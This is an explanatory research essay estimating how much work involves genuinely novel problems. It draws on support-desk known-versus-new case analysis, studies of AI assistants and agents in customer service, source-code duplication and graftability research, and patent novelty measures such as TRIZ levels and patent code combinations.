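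The share of work that is novel could be higher or lower than 18%, because that figure is based on when job titles first appeared. A job that first appeared in the 1970s still counts as new work in 2023, though by then it may have textbooks, training courses and decades of established practice. Other titles are new mainly because demand grew. "Conference planner" entered the index in 1990, but people had been organizing conferences long before that. But a physicist who makes a discovery does not count as doing new work, because the title "physicist" is old.

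The figure is more useful as a guide to how quickly new kinds of work appear. Spread evenly over about 50 years, 18% is a little under 0.4% of workers a year. If a new job takes five years to develop standard methods, about 2% of workers would be in jobs without such methods at any one time, and even they would spend much of the day on email, meetings and other familiar tasks. Five years is a guess, but ten would raise the share to only about 4%.

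Wages offer some evidence that new work becomes familiar over time. Workers in new jobs earn more than similar workers in older ones, and the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative reports that this premium is largest for the most recent job titles. It is also four times as large for new work linked to technology as for other new work. Autor and colleagues argue that the necessary skills are scarce at first and that the premium shrinks as more people learn them. NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* describes a second paper that supports the same pattern, developed independently by other economists with different data. We would expect this pattern if the first cybersecurity analysts had to work out their own methods and later ones could take a course. But the premium measures scarcity, and a skill can be scarce without involving novel problems.

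Even so, recent research suggests that the economy keeps producing novel problems. Autor and Thompson compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and found that 66% of the tasks that disappeared were routine, while 77% of those that appeared were abstract. Investment seems to create new kinds of jobs too. In MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, Autor says that "wherever we make new investments, we end up getting new specializations." During World War II, the US government paid for large factories in certain counties. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in those counties than in similar ones, although there was no such difference in 1940.

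The share of work that is novel can therefore be low even if new problems arrive steadily, because each stops being novel once people know how to solve it. The share at any moment depends on how many new problems arrive and how long they take to become familiar. If AI cut the five years in the example above to one, the proportion of workers in jobs without standard methods would fall from about 2% to 0.4%, even if new kinds of work kept appearing at the same rate.

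## Support desks: counting known and new problems

Technical support desks log every problem that customers bring them, and many also keep written solutions. Comparing the logged problems with those solutions comes closer to a direct count of new problems than any survey or occupational rating. The count covers only one kind of work, though, and a problem counts as new if it is missing from the firm's own records.

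### How the count works

The Consortium for Service Innovation, an association of companies with support operations, promotes a method called Knowledge-Centered Service. Before trying to solve a problem, support staff search a shared database of articles that each describe a problem and its solution. If they find the right article, they link it to the customer's case. If they don't, they solve the problem and write a new article.

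The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Analyzing New vs Known* explains how a firm can measure its share of new problems. The firm picks one area, such as a single product, and lists every case that staff closed in the last 30 to 60 days, with or without a linked article. Where possible, it leaves out cases that customers canceled or in which staff found nothing wrong. Two or three experts go through some examples together until they agree on how to classify them. They then take a random sample, usually 10% to 20% of the cases, and check each one against the database. Checking the whole sample takes four to six hours.

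A problem is known if a correct article already existed, even if the person who handled the case never linked it. The worker surveys lacked this check. The experts can also add a category for problems that everyone on the desk knows how to solve but nobody has written down. Without that category, those problems count as new.

The samples are fairly small. If a desk closes 1,000 cases and the experts read 150 of them and judge 20% to be new, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough for a manager deciding whether to improve the help pages, but too imprecise to detect small changes from one quarter to the next.

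Some of the Consortium's members use a quicker method that compares dates. A problem counts as known if the article linked to the case is older than the case. A computer can do this for every case, but the result depends on staff linking the article that solved the problem. The Consortium reports that many companies have trouble with staff linking general reference articles instead. A new printer fault would then count as known if somebody linked the case to a five-year-old guide to printers. The Consortium therefore recommends the manual method until a company trusts its links.

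Date stamps can also make known problems look new. Joslin (2018), a consultant who has long taught the method, describes a support worker who writes many articles and rarely finds existing ones. The worker is probably writing duplicates, and counting by date stamp would make each one a new problem.

### A rule of thumb of 65% to 85%

Joslin says that 65% to 85% of cases should be known at a desk where the method is well established. SearchUnify's *Know Your Cases, Know Your Impact With Knowbler's New v/s Known Analysis*, a brochure for software that does this analysis, repeats the range and adds that 75% of support tickets are repetitive. Neither source gives data. The Consortium's guides explain how to measure the ratio but report no results from member companies. So the figures that are easy to find are practitioners' rules of thumb about what a good desk should achieve, not measurements.

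If the range is right, at most 15% to 35% of cases are new. Joslin puts cases that staff close without linking any article in a separate "unknown" category. Some of those are familiar problems that staff solved from memory, so the true share of new cases would be lower.

Many of the new cases are probably not novel problems in any stronger sense. A desk that has just adopted the method has an empty database, so almost everything it solves is new. Even at an established desk, the first customer to report that an accounting program crashes after a Windows update has a new problem by this measure, although dozens of people may have posted the fix online. The measure also errs in the other direction, because Joslin advises staff who have to pass a problem to specialists to write an article about how to pass it on. The next such case then counts as known, even though nobody at the desk can solve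 it.

A count of cases also understates the share of time spent on new problems. Joslin and the Consortium both say that new problems take longer to solve, but neither says how much longer. If they take three times as long as known ones, a desk where 20% of cases are new spends 43% of its time on them.

### Why a desk's share of new problems rises

A support desk receives only the problems that customers fail to solve themselves, and those are not a random sample. Suppose customers have 1,000 problems, of which 900 are known. The firm publishes its solutions online, and customers use them to solve 800 of the known problems.

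| | Known | New | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| All problems customers meet | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Solved through self-service | 800 | 0 | 0% |
| Reaching the desk | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The desk's share of new problems has risen from 10% to 50%, although customers' problems have not changed. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *KDA Measures* gives a milder hypothetical case, in which the share rises from 30% to 40% while the number of new problems stays about the same. Support staff often believe their work is becoming more complex, which the Consortium attributes to the changing mix of cases.

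The change can also make a desk look less efficient. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Self-Service Success* warns managers that the average time and cost per case will rise as customers solve more problems themselves. If a known problem takes 10 minutes and a new one takes 30, the average in the example rises from 12 minutes to 20, even though the desk's total work falls from 200 hours to 67.

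It is hard to estimate the mix of new and known problems that customers meet from the mix that reaches a support desk. The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Optimize and Innovate* cites data from member companies that put less than 3% of customers' efforts to find a solution at the support desk. The rest take place on help pages, in user communities and on social networks. But this figure counts efforts, not problems, and one customer may try five web pages before calling about a single problem. Some new problems also never reach the desk, because other users solve them or the customer gives up. The share of problems that are new is probably higher at the desk than among all the problems customers meet, but nobody can say by how much without studying the other channels.

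The same arithmetic applies to any job in which a machine takes over the familiar part. In a model of customer service by Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, chatbots and junior staff act as gatekeepers, passing the problems they cannot solve to experts. BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs support desks for universities, told the researchers that engineers train its chatbots on the most frequent questions first and add rarer ones gradually. As a chatbot learns to answer more questions, a growing share of the cases that reach staff will be unusual. This may explain part of the rise in complex problems that workers reported between the OECD's two surveys. It also means that a firm whose remaining staff spend half their time on new problems cannot conclude that half of its original work was new.

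### An assistant that learns from past cases

If most problems are already on record in the firm, a machine that has learned from the record should help workers who have not seen those problems before. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) tested this with data on 5,172 support workers and 3 million chats. The workers, most of them in the Philippines, answered questions from small American businesses about a large company's business software. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, most of it spent working out what was wrong. Many of these problems would therefore count as complex under the OECD's half-hour threshold, even when the solution was in the company's documentation.

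The assistant was built on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its developers trained it further on past support chats, giving more weight to the best workers' chats. It suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the worker decided what to use. The company introduced it gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare workers who had just received it with those who had not. They also controlled for each worker's usual performance and length of service.

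Workers with the assistant solved 15% more problems per hour on average, up from about 2.0 to 2.3. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their cases. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. Some of the improvement lasted during outages, mainly among workers who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely, so they had apparently learned to solve problems that the firm already knew how to solve. However, outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

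A randomized experiment at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a similar pattern (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). An AI assistant diagnosed customers' problems and proposed solutions. It sped up chats and raised customer ratings on average, with the largest benefits for weaker workers. The top fifth of workers received lower ratings, and more of their customers came back with the same problem within three days. Across all workers, the share of customers who came back did not change significantly, so the assistant seems to have improved the service more than the solutions.

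### Which problems the assistant helped with most

Brynjolfsson and his coauthors also examined whether the gain depended on how common a problem was. They used another language model to sort the chats by topic. Half of all chats were about either payroll and taxes or account access, and the 16 most common topics made up more than 90%.

The assistant shortened chats on moderately rare topics the most. It cut their length by 14% for topics between the 75th and 90th percentiles of rarity, compared with about 10% for the two most common topics and 11% for the rarest tenth of chats. The differences amount to only a minute or two per chat, and the economists did not know whether individual chats ended with a solution. But the pattern is plausible. Even a new worker can reset a password without help, while the rarest topics gave the system few examples to learn from. Moderately rare topics gave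 it enough examples, and workers often had too little experience with them.

Another comparison supports this explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at how often each worker had handled a topic, holding constant the topic's overall frequency and therefore how much the system could have learned about it. With the assistant, chats became 15% shorter for the topics a worker met least often and 10% shorter for those they met most often. The assistant was therefore most useful for problems that were new to the worker but familiar to the firm.

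None of these figures measures how well the assistant handled problems that were new to the firm. A topic can be rare without its problems being new. Deducting child support from an employee's wages came up infrequently, but there are established rules for it. Payroll was the most common topic, yet a chat about it could involve a software bug that nobody had seen before. When the system had too little training data on a topic, it made no suggestion. Today's models have far more general knowledge than GPT-3 had, even without a firm's records, so the gain may no longer be smaller for rare topics.

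An AI that learns from past cases also depends on people to keep solving new ones. The best workers at the software company followed the assistant's suggestions more and more over time, although this slightly reduced the quality of their chats. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors worry that if these workers contribute fewer solutions of their own, later versions of the system will be worse at new problems. They found no sign of a decline during the study, which covered only the first months of use.

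### What automated desks pass to people

More recent systems talk to customers directly and hand cases over to a person when necessary. They do this for many reasons besides novelty, so the cases they hand over are not a good measure of novel work.

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 support workers and 680,676 chats. The company considered only 5.8% of the chats standardized enough for its AI to handle. The AI took 11,069 of these under human supervision.

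| What happened to the chat | Share of chats the AI took |
|---|---|
| The AI finished it alone | 35.0% |
| Software passed it on because the problem was beyond the AI | 44.1% |
| Software passed it on because the customer was frustrated or doubtful | 8.6% |
| The supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% |

If the AI had taken every eligible chat, it would have finished about 2% of all chats alone. That figure mostly reflects what a system from early 2024 could do, and the other 98% were not necessarily novel. Alibaba's support workers follow decision trees with set responses for common problems, and an older chatbot had normally dealt with the easiest questions before customers reached them. When the AI finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem than after a comparable chat with a person, though they gave it lower ratings.

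Newer systems handle much more. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes five AI agents at the digital bank Nubank. Engineers turned the bank's written procedures for support staff into step-by-step routines for the agents. An agent passes a case to a person if the case falls outside these routines, if the agent cannot retrieve the data it needs, or if it has low confidence in its answer. Only the first reason is close to novelty, and even a case outside the routines may be familiar to an experienced employee. For questions about card delivery, the share of customers who got help without a person was 29 percentage points higher than with the bank's earlier system.

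In four of the five areas, the AI's customer satisfaction score was within about 10 points of that of expert staff. In debt management, which the researchers call the hardest area, it was 23.6 points lower. But the staff and the AI handle different cases, and Gupta and colleagues point out that a firm can raise its AI's score by sending difficult cases and angry customers straight to staff. These gaps may therefore make the AI look better than it is.

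Another obstacle is finding out what the problem is. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested AI agents on simulated complaints. The agents did relatively well when the remedy was fairly clear, as with a product replacement or a disputed charge, but struggled when they had to work out what information they were missing and ask the customer for it over several turns. Such complaints can still have a standard solution. A customer who says "it stopped working again" may just need a refund, but finding that out requires asking the right questions.

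AI can also shorten the time a problem stays new. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from records of what support staff do on screen and from their corrections to its suggestions. It carries out the steps it is confident about and leaves the rest to staff. In use, it automated 45% of sessions and cut average handling time by 39% without lowering the quality of support. It can begin to automate part of a new process within two weeks, though staff must first handle enough cases for it to learn from.

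## Source code: how much has been written before

Programmers leave a fuller record of their work than support desks do, because their solutions are text. Software teams keep every version of their code, and millions of projects publish theirs, so researchers can check automatically whether somebody had already written a given line, function or file. Most of these studies use code from before 2020, so they measure how people programmed before AI wrote much of the code. They detect repeated text, which is only indirect evidence of repeated problems.

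### Assembling programs from old fragments

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, ask how much of a new project a programmer could finish using only code copied and pasted from existing projects. They collected about 6,000 open-source projects in C, C++ and Java, about 420 million lines in total, and tried to assemble each project from fragments of the others.

The fragments are runs of tokens, the words and symbols of a programming language. For example, the line `if ((path[dlen] == '/'))` has 11 tokens. Suppose we look for matching runs of eight tokens. If another project contains `while (path[dlen] == '/')`, the two lines share such a run, from the parenthesis before `path` to the parenthesis after the slash, so those eight tokens count as redundant. A project's syntactic redundancy is the share of its tokens that fall in at least one such match. If this line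 were the whole project, its redundancy would be 8/11, or 73%.

Names make the comparison harder. The lines `area = width * height` and `cost = price * hours` do the same thing but share no names. Gabel and Su therefore ran each comparison twice, once with the original names and once with neutral placeholders. The table gives the range of the median results for the three languages.

| Length of fragment | Approximate lines | Redundant, original names | Redundant, names replaced |
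|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3 | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens | 5 | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 11 | 0–2% | 2–5% |
| 120 tokens | 17 | 0–1% | 1–3% |

Apart from the names, almost all single-line fragments had been written before, but almost no 11-line fragments had been. Because Gabel and Su excluded identical files, files with the same name and the standard opening lines that load libraries, they think most of the short matches arose by coincidence rather than copying. Many longer fragments nearly matched other code. When Gabel and Su allowed one token in 20 to differ, the median for Java with names replaced rose from 72% to 88%.

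A larger collection of code would probably not have changed the results much. Gabel and Su checked this for only one project, a strategy game, by repeating the comparison with samples that grew from about 1,000 files to 600,000. The game's redundancy rose quickly at first but had almost stopped rising before they had used half the files.

As with the consultancy engineer's week, the answer depends heavily on how finely the work is divided. With names replaced, 2% of the code is new when it is compared one line at a time and at least 97% is new when it is compared 17 lines at a time, and neither figure is the true one.

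### Building changes from existing lines

Much programming consists of changing a program that already exists. *The Plastic Surgery Hypothesis* (Barr, Brun and colleagues, 2014) studied 15,723 commits made to 12 Java projects between 2004 and 2012. A commit is a batch of edits that a programmer saves together, such as a bug fix. The paper tested an assumption behind early tools for automatic bug repair, that a program usually already contains the code needed to repair it.

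The graftability of a change is the share of its lines that already exist in some other body of code. Lines must match exactly, including names, except for spacing, comments and some punctuation. The measure excludes deleted lines.

Suppose a programmer adds ten lines to an online shop's software so that it rejects expired discount codes. Four of the lines, including `return false`, already appear in the current version. A fifth appeared in an earlier version until someone deleted it. Two of the ten, again including `return false`, also appear in other companies' programs. The change is 40% graftable from the current version, 10% from deleted code and 20% from other projects. If both lines found in other projects are among the four in the current version, only five of the ten lines already existed in any of these sources.

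On average, 43% of the lines in the real changes already existed in the current version of the same project. About another 5% appeared in code that had been deleted from it. Other projects contained 9%, but some of those lines were probably in the current version too, so the three figures shouldn't be added. About 11% of the changes consisted entirely of lines already in the current version, while 16% contained none. Most of the matches (57%) were single lines, so programmers were rarely reproducing whole passages.

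The 9% for other projects is low compared with Gabel and Su's results for single lines, but Barr and colleagues compared whole lines with their original names and had 11 other projects to search instead of thousands. A line that contains `discountCode` is unlikely to appear in a database engine, even if the engine does something equivalent.

A smaller study, *Do the Fix Ingredients Already Exist?* (Martinez, Weimer and Monperrus, 2014), examined lines and tokens separately in 7,076 commits to six Java projects. Depending on the project, 3% to 17% of commits added only lines that had appeared earlier in the same project, while 31% to 52% added only tokens (individual names, numbers and symbols) that had appeared earlier. Most commits in the second group still contained at least one line that was new to the project, so programmers were often combining existing tokens in new ways.

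All of this code was open source, and commercial programming could be different. In *The Uniqueness of Changes*, Ray, Nagappan and colleagues (2015) studied more than 17 million changed lines from Linux and two Microsoft projects. They counted an edit as repeated only if it was part of a stretch of about seven or eight lines that matched another stretch in the same project, and if programmers had made the same kind of edit in both places. By this standard, 75% and 83% of the changes in the Microsoft projects were unique, compared with 87% in Linux. The commercial code was slightly more repetitive, but most changes of this length were new to the project.

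Repetition varies widely around these averages, depending on the kind of work. In Linux, 94% of changes to one part that handles sound devices were repeats, while 97% of changes to one part of the file system were unique. Sound devices tend to need similar software, so a programmer adding support for a new one can follow the pattern used for the last.

### Copied files and the role of libraries

The most widely quoted figures on repeated code come from *DéjàVu* (Lopes, Maj and colleagues, 2017), which compared whole files. It examined 428 million files from about 4.5 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It found only 85 million distinct files, even though it excluded forks, which are copies of projects made with GitHub's own copying function.

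| Language | Files | Distinct files | Distinct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 43.7 million | 60% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 million | 16.4 million | 27% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 9.2 million | 29% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 15.6 million | 6% |
| All four | 427.8 million | 84.9 million | 20% |

According to the table, GitHub could have deleted 80% of these files without losing any content. The paper's summary gives the share of copies as 70%, probably because it weights the four languages equally. Their shares are 40%, 73%, 71% and 94%, which average 70%. JavaScript has the 94% share and accounts for 61% of the files, so counting every file equally raises the figure to 80%.

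Most of the copied files belong to libraries, packages of ready-made code that programmers use in their own projects. JavaScript programmers usually install libraries with a tool called npm, which puts them in a folder named `node_modules`. Programmers uploaded this folder with only 6% of JavaScript projects, but it held almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Libraries often depend on other libraries, so a project with the folder typically included 63 different packages, and one included 1,261. Until 2015, npm's official advice was to upload the folder. The amount of copying in JavaScript therefore partly reflects a custom of uploading libraries along with the project.

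The folder explains only part of the copying. *Analyzing Large Code Repositories* (Máj, 2023), a thesis by one of the study's authors, reports that 89% of JavaScript files were still copies after the researchers removed the folder. Programmers also copy popular libraries into their projects by hand. Many nearly identical files came from software tools that generate the same starting files for every new project. Leaving out files with fewer than 50 tokens hardly changed the results, even though the most common file was an empty one, with about 2.2 million copies in Python alone.

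The 80% figure is nearly useless for estimating the novelty share. Copying a library takes a few seconds, so a project can consist almost entirely of copied files even if its programmers spent all their time on the rest. GitHub is also a poor sample of paid work. Máj notes that it includes class assignments and abandoned hobby projects, and that most projects on it are extremely small.

A later study, *On the Nature of Code Cloning in Open-Source Java Projects* (Golubev and Bryksin, 2021), avoids some of these problems. It covers 23,378 projects that at least 50 GitHub users had marked with a star, which excludes most homework. It compares methods, the named blocks of code that each do one job, and ignores very short ones. Of the remaining 11.8 million methods, 35.4% had no close match anywhere in the collection, 31.9% had one only within their own project, and 32.7% had one in another project.

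The figures for methods may be the most useful of the text-based ones, because a method is closer than a line or a file to a piece of work that someone would hand to a colleague. But they don't show which methods were new when someone wrote them. If one programmer writes an original method and 20 others copy it, all 21 have a match. The copies also include code that no person wrote. Golubev and Bryksin looked at 50 methods with more than 10,000 matches each, and most came from files that tools had generated.

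### The supply of new files

Gabel and Su thought it possible that every useful statement in the C language had already been written, though not every useful function. If programmers were also running out of larger things to write, we would expect new files to appear more slowly. *Growth and Duplication of Public Source Code over Time* (Rousseau, Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2019) found no sign of such a slowdown in Software Heritage, an archive of public code that held about 4 billion distinct files in February 2018.

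The researchers dated each file by the first commit that contained it. For about 20 years, the number of original files grew by roughly 45% a year, doubling every 22 months. The number of original commits grew by about 31% a year, doubling every 30 months. The average number of original files per commit therefore doubled about every seven years, and the researchers leave the reason open.

A file needs very little new content to count as "original." The archive keeps every version of a file, so a programmer who corrects one spelling mistake in a 500-line file has created an original file. The number of people publishing code also grew enormously over the period. The growth in original files shows that people kept writing and editing software, which they could have done without meeting any problem that was new to the world.

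### New text and new problems

Code that is new as text can still be an entirely familiar solution. Two online shops can calculate sales tax in exactly the same way, even if one calls the amount `orderTotal` and the other `basketSum`. Gabel and Su found that in a typical Java project, matching fragments of 20 tokens, or about three lines, covered only 10% of the text with the original names, but 72% after they replaced the names. Much of what looked original in passages of that length was therefore just naming.

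Conversely, familiar code can express a new idea. The first program to rank web pages by the links between them could have been written with ordinary loops, additions and divisions. Ray and colleagues give a less dramatic example from Linux. In February 2013, Johannes Berg changed the software for a wireless network device so that it no longer toggled a particular setting. Three months later, Larry Finger added three nearly identical lines to the software for a related device, but his stated purpose was to fix a problem with connecting to some networks. Finger may have copied the lines from Berg's change, in which case the solution was familiar, but the text alone doesn't show whether he did.

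Graftability is also measured in hindsight. Barr and colleagues searched elsewhere for the lines in finished changes, whereas a programmer has to decide which lines to write before the change exists. Log4j, one of the projects that Martinez and colleagues studied, had used 43,313 distinct lines by the end of the period. Those lines can form about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ four-line sequences, nearly all of them nonsense. A problem solved by one of those sequences is familiar if somebody already knows which one works and may be novel if nobody does, but the solution would be 100% graftable either way.

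After adjusting for the size of the change, Barr and colleagues found that new features were about 2 percentage points more graftable than bug fixes, a difference that could easily be chance. The type of change explained only about 0.1% of the variation in graftability. If graftability measured the novelty of problems, we might have expected new features to score lower than bug fixes. Barr and colleagues had also thought this likely, because the same bug often appears in several places and someone may already have fixed it in one of them.

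This result may mean that graftability doesn't detect how new a problem is, or that new features don't pose newer problems than bugs do. The second explanation is somewhat plausible. A login page may be a new feature for one shop, but many others have already built one, while an intermittent bug can baffle everyone who looks at it. But if novelty had much effect on graftability, it would be surprising for five quite different types of work to have almost the same score. It seems more likely that programmers use the same stock of everyday lines for whatever they are doing.

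The text of code does give some evidence of whether the problem was new. Ray and colleagues found that unique changes were more likely than repeated ones to introduce bugs, as we would expect if they were more often attempts at unfamiliar problems. But repeated changes may also be safer simply because someone has already tested the same code elsewhere. Gabel and Su noticed that a program for stitching photographs into panoramas had unusually low redundancy even for short fragments, and suggested that this was because its subject was specialized. Specialized work isn't necessarily novel, though, as with the dentist who fills a cavity.

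### What libraries hide

Libraries inflate the share of copied files on GitHub, but they cause studies of the code that programmers write themselves to understate how much has been written before. A programmer who needs to sort a list of customers can write `sort(customers)` and let a library do the sorting. The sorting method is among the most familiar solutions in computing, but it never appears in the programmer's own code.

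Suppose a project needs 1,000 lines of code. Libraries provide 900, and the programmer writes the other 100, half of which match lines that exist elsewhere.

| What the researcher counts | Lines | New lines | Share new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the programmer wrote | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| The program with its libraries | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The project is the same in both rows. A researcher who counts everything will get 5% if the programmer uploads the libraries along with the project, and 50% if the programmer only names them in a list. Libraries already solve many of the problems that programmers most often share, and code written by hand is what remains, much like the cases that reach a support desk after self-service.

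Code also doesn't show how long the work behind it took. The median bug fix in the study by Barr and colleagues was 11 lines long. A programmer could type that in a minute or two, but might have spent either ten minutes or two weeks finding out what was wrong. If all 11 lines are ordinary, none of these measurements would reflect the two weeks.

Together, these objections mean that the studies set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the novelty share of programming. A better estimate would need something like the support desks' method. Experienced programmers could take a random sample of commits, read each one's discussion, and check whether a solution was already available in the project, in a library or online. They could also ask the person who made each commit how long the work took. This would be slow, but studying a few hundred commits this way would probably be more informative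 than analysing another billion lines of text.

The studies are relevant to the claim that AI only reworks what it has seen. Almost every passage of 11 lines or more is new as text, even in programs that do familiar things. A machine that could only repeat passages from its training data therefore couldn't write ordinary software. An AI that writes working programs must at least be able to recombine what it has seen, and if most programming problems are familiar, recombination could be enough for a large part of the work.

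### Repetition in the age of AI

Copied code can make it hard to tell whether an AI is recombining code or remembering it. When *DéjàVu* appeared, researchers were training early models on code from GitHub and usually testing them on files they had held back. *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018) points out that if the same file is in both the training and test data, a model will look better than it is. Removing identical files helps, but Gabel and Su's results suggest that many passages in the test files would still match passages in the training data except for the names used in the code.

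AI might also make software more repetitive, since many programmers now get suggestions from the same few models. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues, 2026) compared the functions within each of 50 long-lived open-source projects in 2021, 2024 and 2026. All 50 had started to use AI coding agents, which edit and test code on their own. In the 25 Java projects, functions became less alike, both in their wording and in what they did. In the 25 Python projects, their similarity did not change significantly. An effect would be hard to detect in projects this old, because much of the code in their 2026 versions probably predates AI coding tools.

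*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) gives a more direct answer by comparing individual files. In its sample, 27.6% of lines in human-written files were duplicates, compared with 14.3% in AI-generated files. Nearly all of the difference came from text that the human-written files shared with other files. The sample had up to two human-written files for every AI-generated one, which gave the human-written files more chances to match one another, but a check for this still found more duplication across files in the human-written ones.

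By the standard of Gabel and Su or Barr and colleagues, then, AI seems to write more original code than people do. But *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) found that AI agents were also more likely than human developers to write code that does the same job as existing code in different words. An agent that needs to format a date may write a new function without noticing that the project already has one. A person would be more likely to find the old function and use it or copy it. The agent's version counts as new text, although the project already contained a solution. Reviewers did not seem to mind, and they commented less negatively on the agents' changes than on those by human developers.

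## Patents: how much invention recombines what exists

Source code and support records seldom show whether a problem was new to the world. Patents are better evidence, because an inventor can get one only if an examiner accepts that the invention is useful, new and not obvious. Researchers have used patents to study how novel inventions are and how much of each one already existed. Patents cover only a small and unusual part of work, but if even inventors mostly recombine what exists, we would expect people in ordinary jobs to do the same.

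### Altshuller's five levels

Genrich Altshuller, a Soviet engineer who developed the TRIZ method for inventing, graded inventions by how far they departed from existing technology. His example of the lowest level, in *Creativity as an Exact Science* (Altshuller, 1979), is a pipe that carries liquid oxygen into a furnace of molten metal. To keep the oxygen from turning into gas inside the pipe, the inventors surrounded the pipe with 15 to 20 millimeters of insulation. Altshuller reports that anyone, including schoolchildren, can solve this problem in a few tries, though the certificate for the invention names ten inventors.

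At the second level, an invention changes an existing object slightly. In electric welding, for example, the arc is so bright that the welder can't see the duller drops of metal around it. A stronger lamp would help but would complicate the equipment, and switching the arc off from time to time would slow the work. The inventors instead added a curved mirror to the welder's face shield to focus the arc's own light on the metal.

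A third-level invention changes the object fundamentally, a fourth-level one changes it completely, and a fifth-level one changes the whole technical system around it. *Levels of Solutions* (Rantanen, 1997) describes each level by the knowledge it requires and the number of possibilities the inventor chooses from, and gives the share of patents that Altshuller found at each level in two sets.

| Level | Knowledge required | Possibilities | Example | 1965–1969 | 1982 |
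|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One profession | A few | Insulated oxygen pipe | 32% | 39% |
| 2 | One industry | Tens | Welder's mirror | 45% | 55% |
| 3 | Other industries | Hundreds | Ballpoint pen | 19% | 6% |
| 4 | New scientific knowledge | Thousands or tens of thousands | Integrated circuit | 4% | None |
| 5 | A new discovery | Hundreds of thousands or millions | Transistor | 0.3% | None |

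In the 1960s patents, 77% of inventions needed no knowledge from outside the inventor's industry. Another 19% drew on knowledge from other industries, which means much of the solution was probably new to the inventor's industry but already known elsewhere. Only about 4% relied on new science.

Counting inventions may understate how much effort goes into the higher levels. If inventors had to try 5, 50, 500, 5,000 and 500,000 possibilities at levels 1 to 5, and every trial took the same time, level 5 would account for 82% of all trials, and levels 1 and 2 together for just over 1%. These figures are far too extreme, because real inventors rule out most possibilities without trying them. But novel work could well be a small share of inventions and a much larger share of the hours spent inventing.

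Rantanen accepts that the grading is partly subjective, but thinks people largely agree on which inventions belong at the top. But Rantanen puts the bicycle at level 5 with penicillin, although it is hard to name the scientific discovery behind the bicycle. The grade also depends on the date. Using memory metal in a coupling was a level 4 invention in the early 1960s. Rantanen suggests that a new use of this alloy, which returns to its original shape when heated, might now be level 3, because engineers know the material fairly well.

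The absence of levels 4 and 5 in 1982 may mean very little. Altshuller took the earlier patents from 14 patent classes and the later ones from only three, which may have covered mature technologies. Rantanen does not give the number of patents, but shares of 39%, 55% and 6% could come from as few as 31 patents (12, 17 and 2). A random sample of 31 would have about a one in four chance of including none from the top two levels, even if their true share was still 4.3%.

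In a much larger exercise, the Belgian consultancy CREAX graded about 150,000 US patents granted since 1985 (Mann and Dewulf, 2003, *Updating TRIZ*). Level 1 was less common than in Altshuller's results, levels 2 and 3 were more common, and level 4 was slightly rarer. Mann and Dewulf think inventors now look beyond their own organizations more often, partly because patent data is easier to get. But the patents came from a different country, and different people graded them with the help of software, so some of the shift may come from the grading.

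### Technology codes as a vocabulary

In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues used patent codes instead of expert grades. US patent examiners assign these codes to inventions so that they can search for earlier inventions. There are about 161,000 codes, grouped into 474 classes. Code 505/160, for example, is in the superconductor technology class and covers the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. Examiners code only the technologies responsible for what is new about an invention.

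Youn and colleagues treat the codes as a vocabulary. A patent can introduce a new code, combine existing codes in a new way, or repeat a combination that an earlier patent used. They illustrate this with five imaginary patents.

| Year | Patent | Codes | New combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Yes |
| 1 | 2 | A, B | Yes |
| 2 | 3 | A, B | No |
| 2 | 4 | C, D, E | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | E | Yes |

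Four of the five patents (80%) introduced a new combination, meaning an exact set of codes that no earlier patent had. Patent 5 counts as new even though patent 4 had already used its only code, E, because E had never appeared alone.

About 60% of US patents from 1790 to 2010 introduced a new combination of technology codes, and 40% reused an existing one. These figures count a single code as a combination, but 77% of patents had two or more codes, and the share with only one fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%. A single-code patent counts as new only if it is the first to use that code alone. There are about 161,000 codes, so such patents make up at most 2% of all patents. That leaves at least 58% of all patents that combined two or more codes in a new way, or roughly three-quarters of the patents with several codes.

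New codes became rare after about 1870. By the late nineteenth century, patents contained about 150,000 of today's codes, and the remaining 11,000 or so appeared over roughly the next century. The old codes remained useful, though, and 89% of all codes appear on patents filed since 2000.

Strumsky and Lobo, who co-wrote the paper, have sorted inventions into originations, combinations and refinements. If an origination is a patent with a new code and a refinement is one that reuses an existing combination, the figures above imply that at most 2% of patents over the whole period were originations, about 58% were combinations and about 40% were refinements. Since the late nineteenth century, originations have made up well under 1% of patents.

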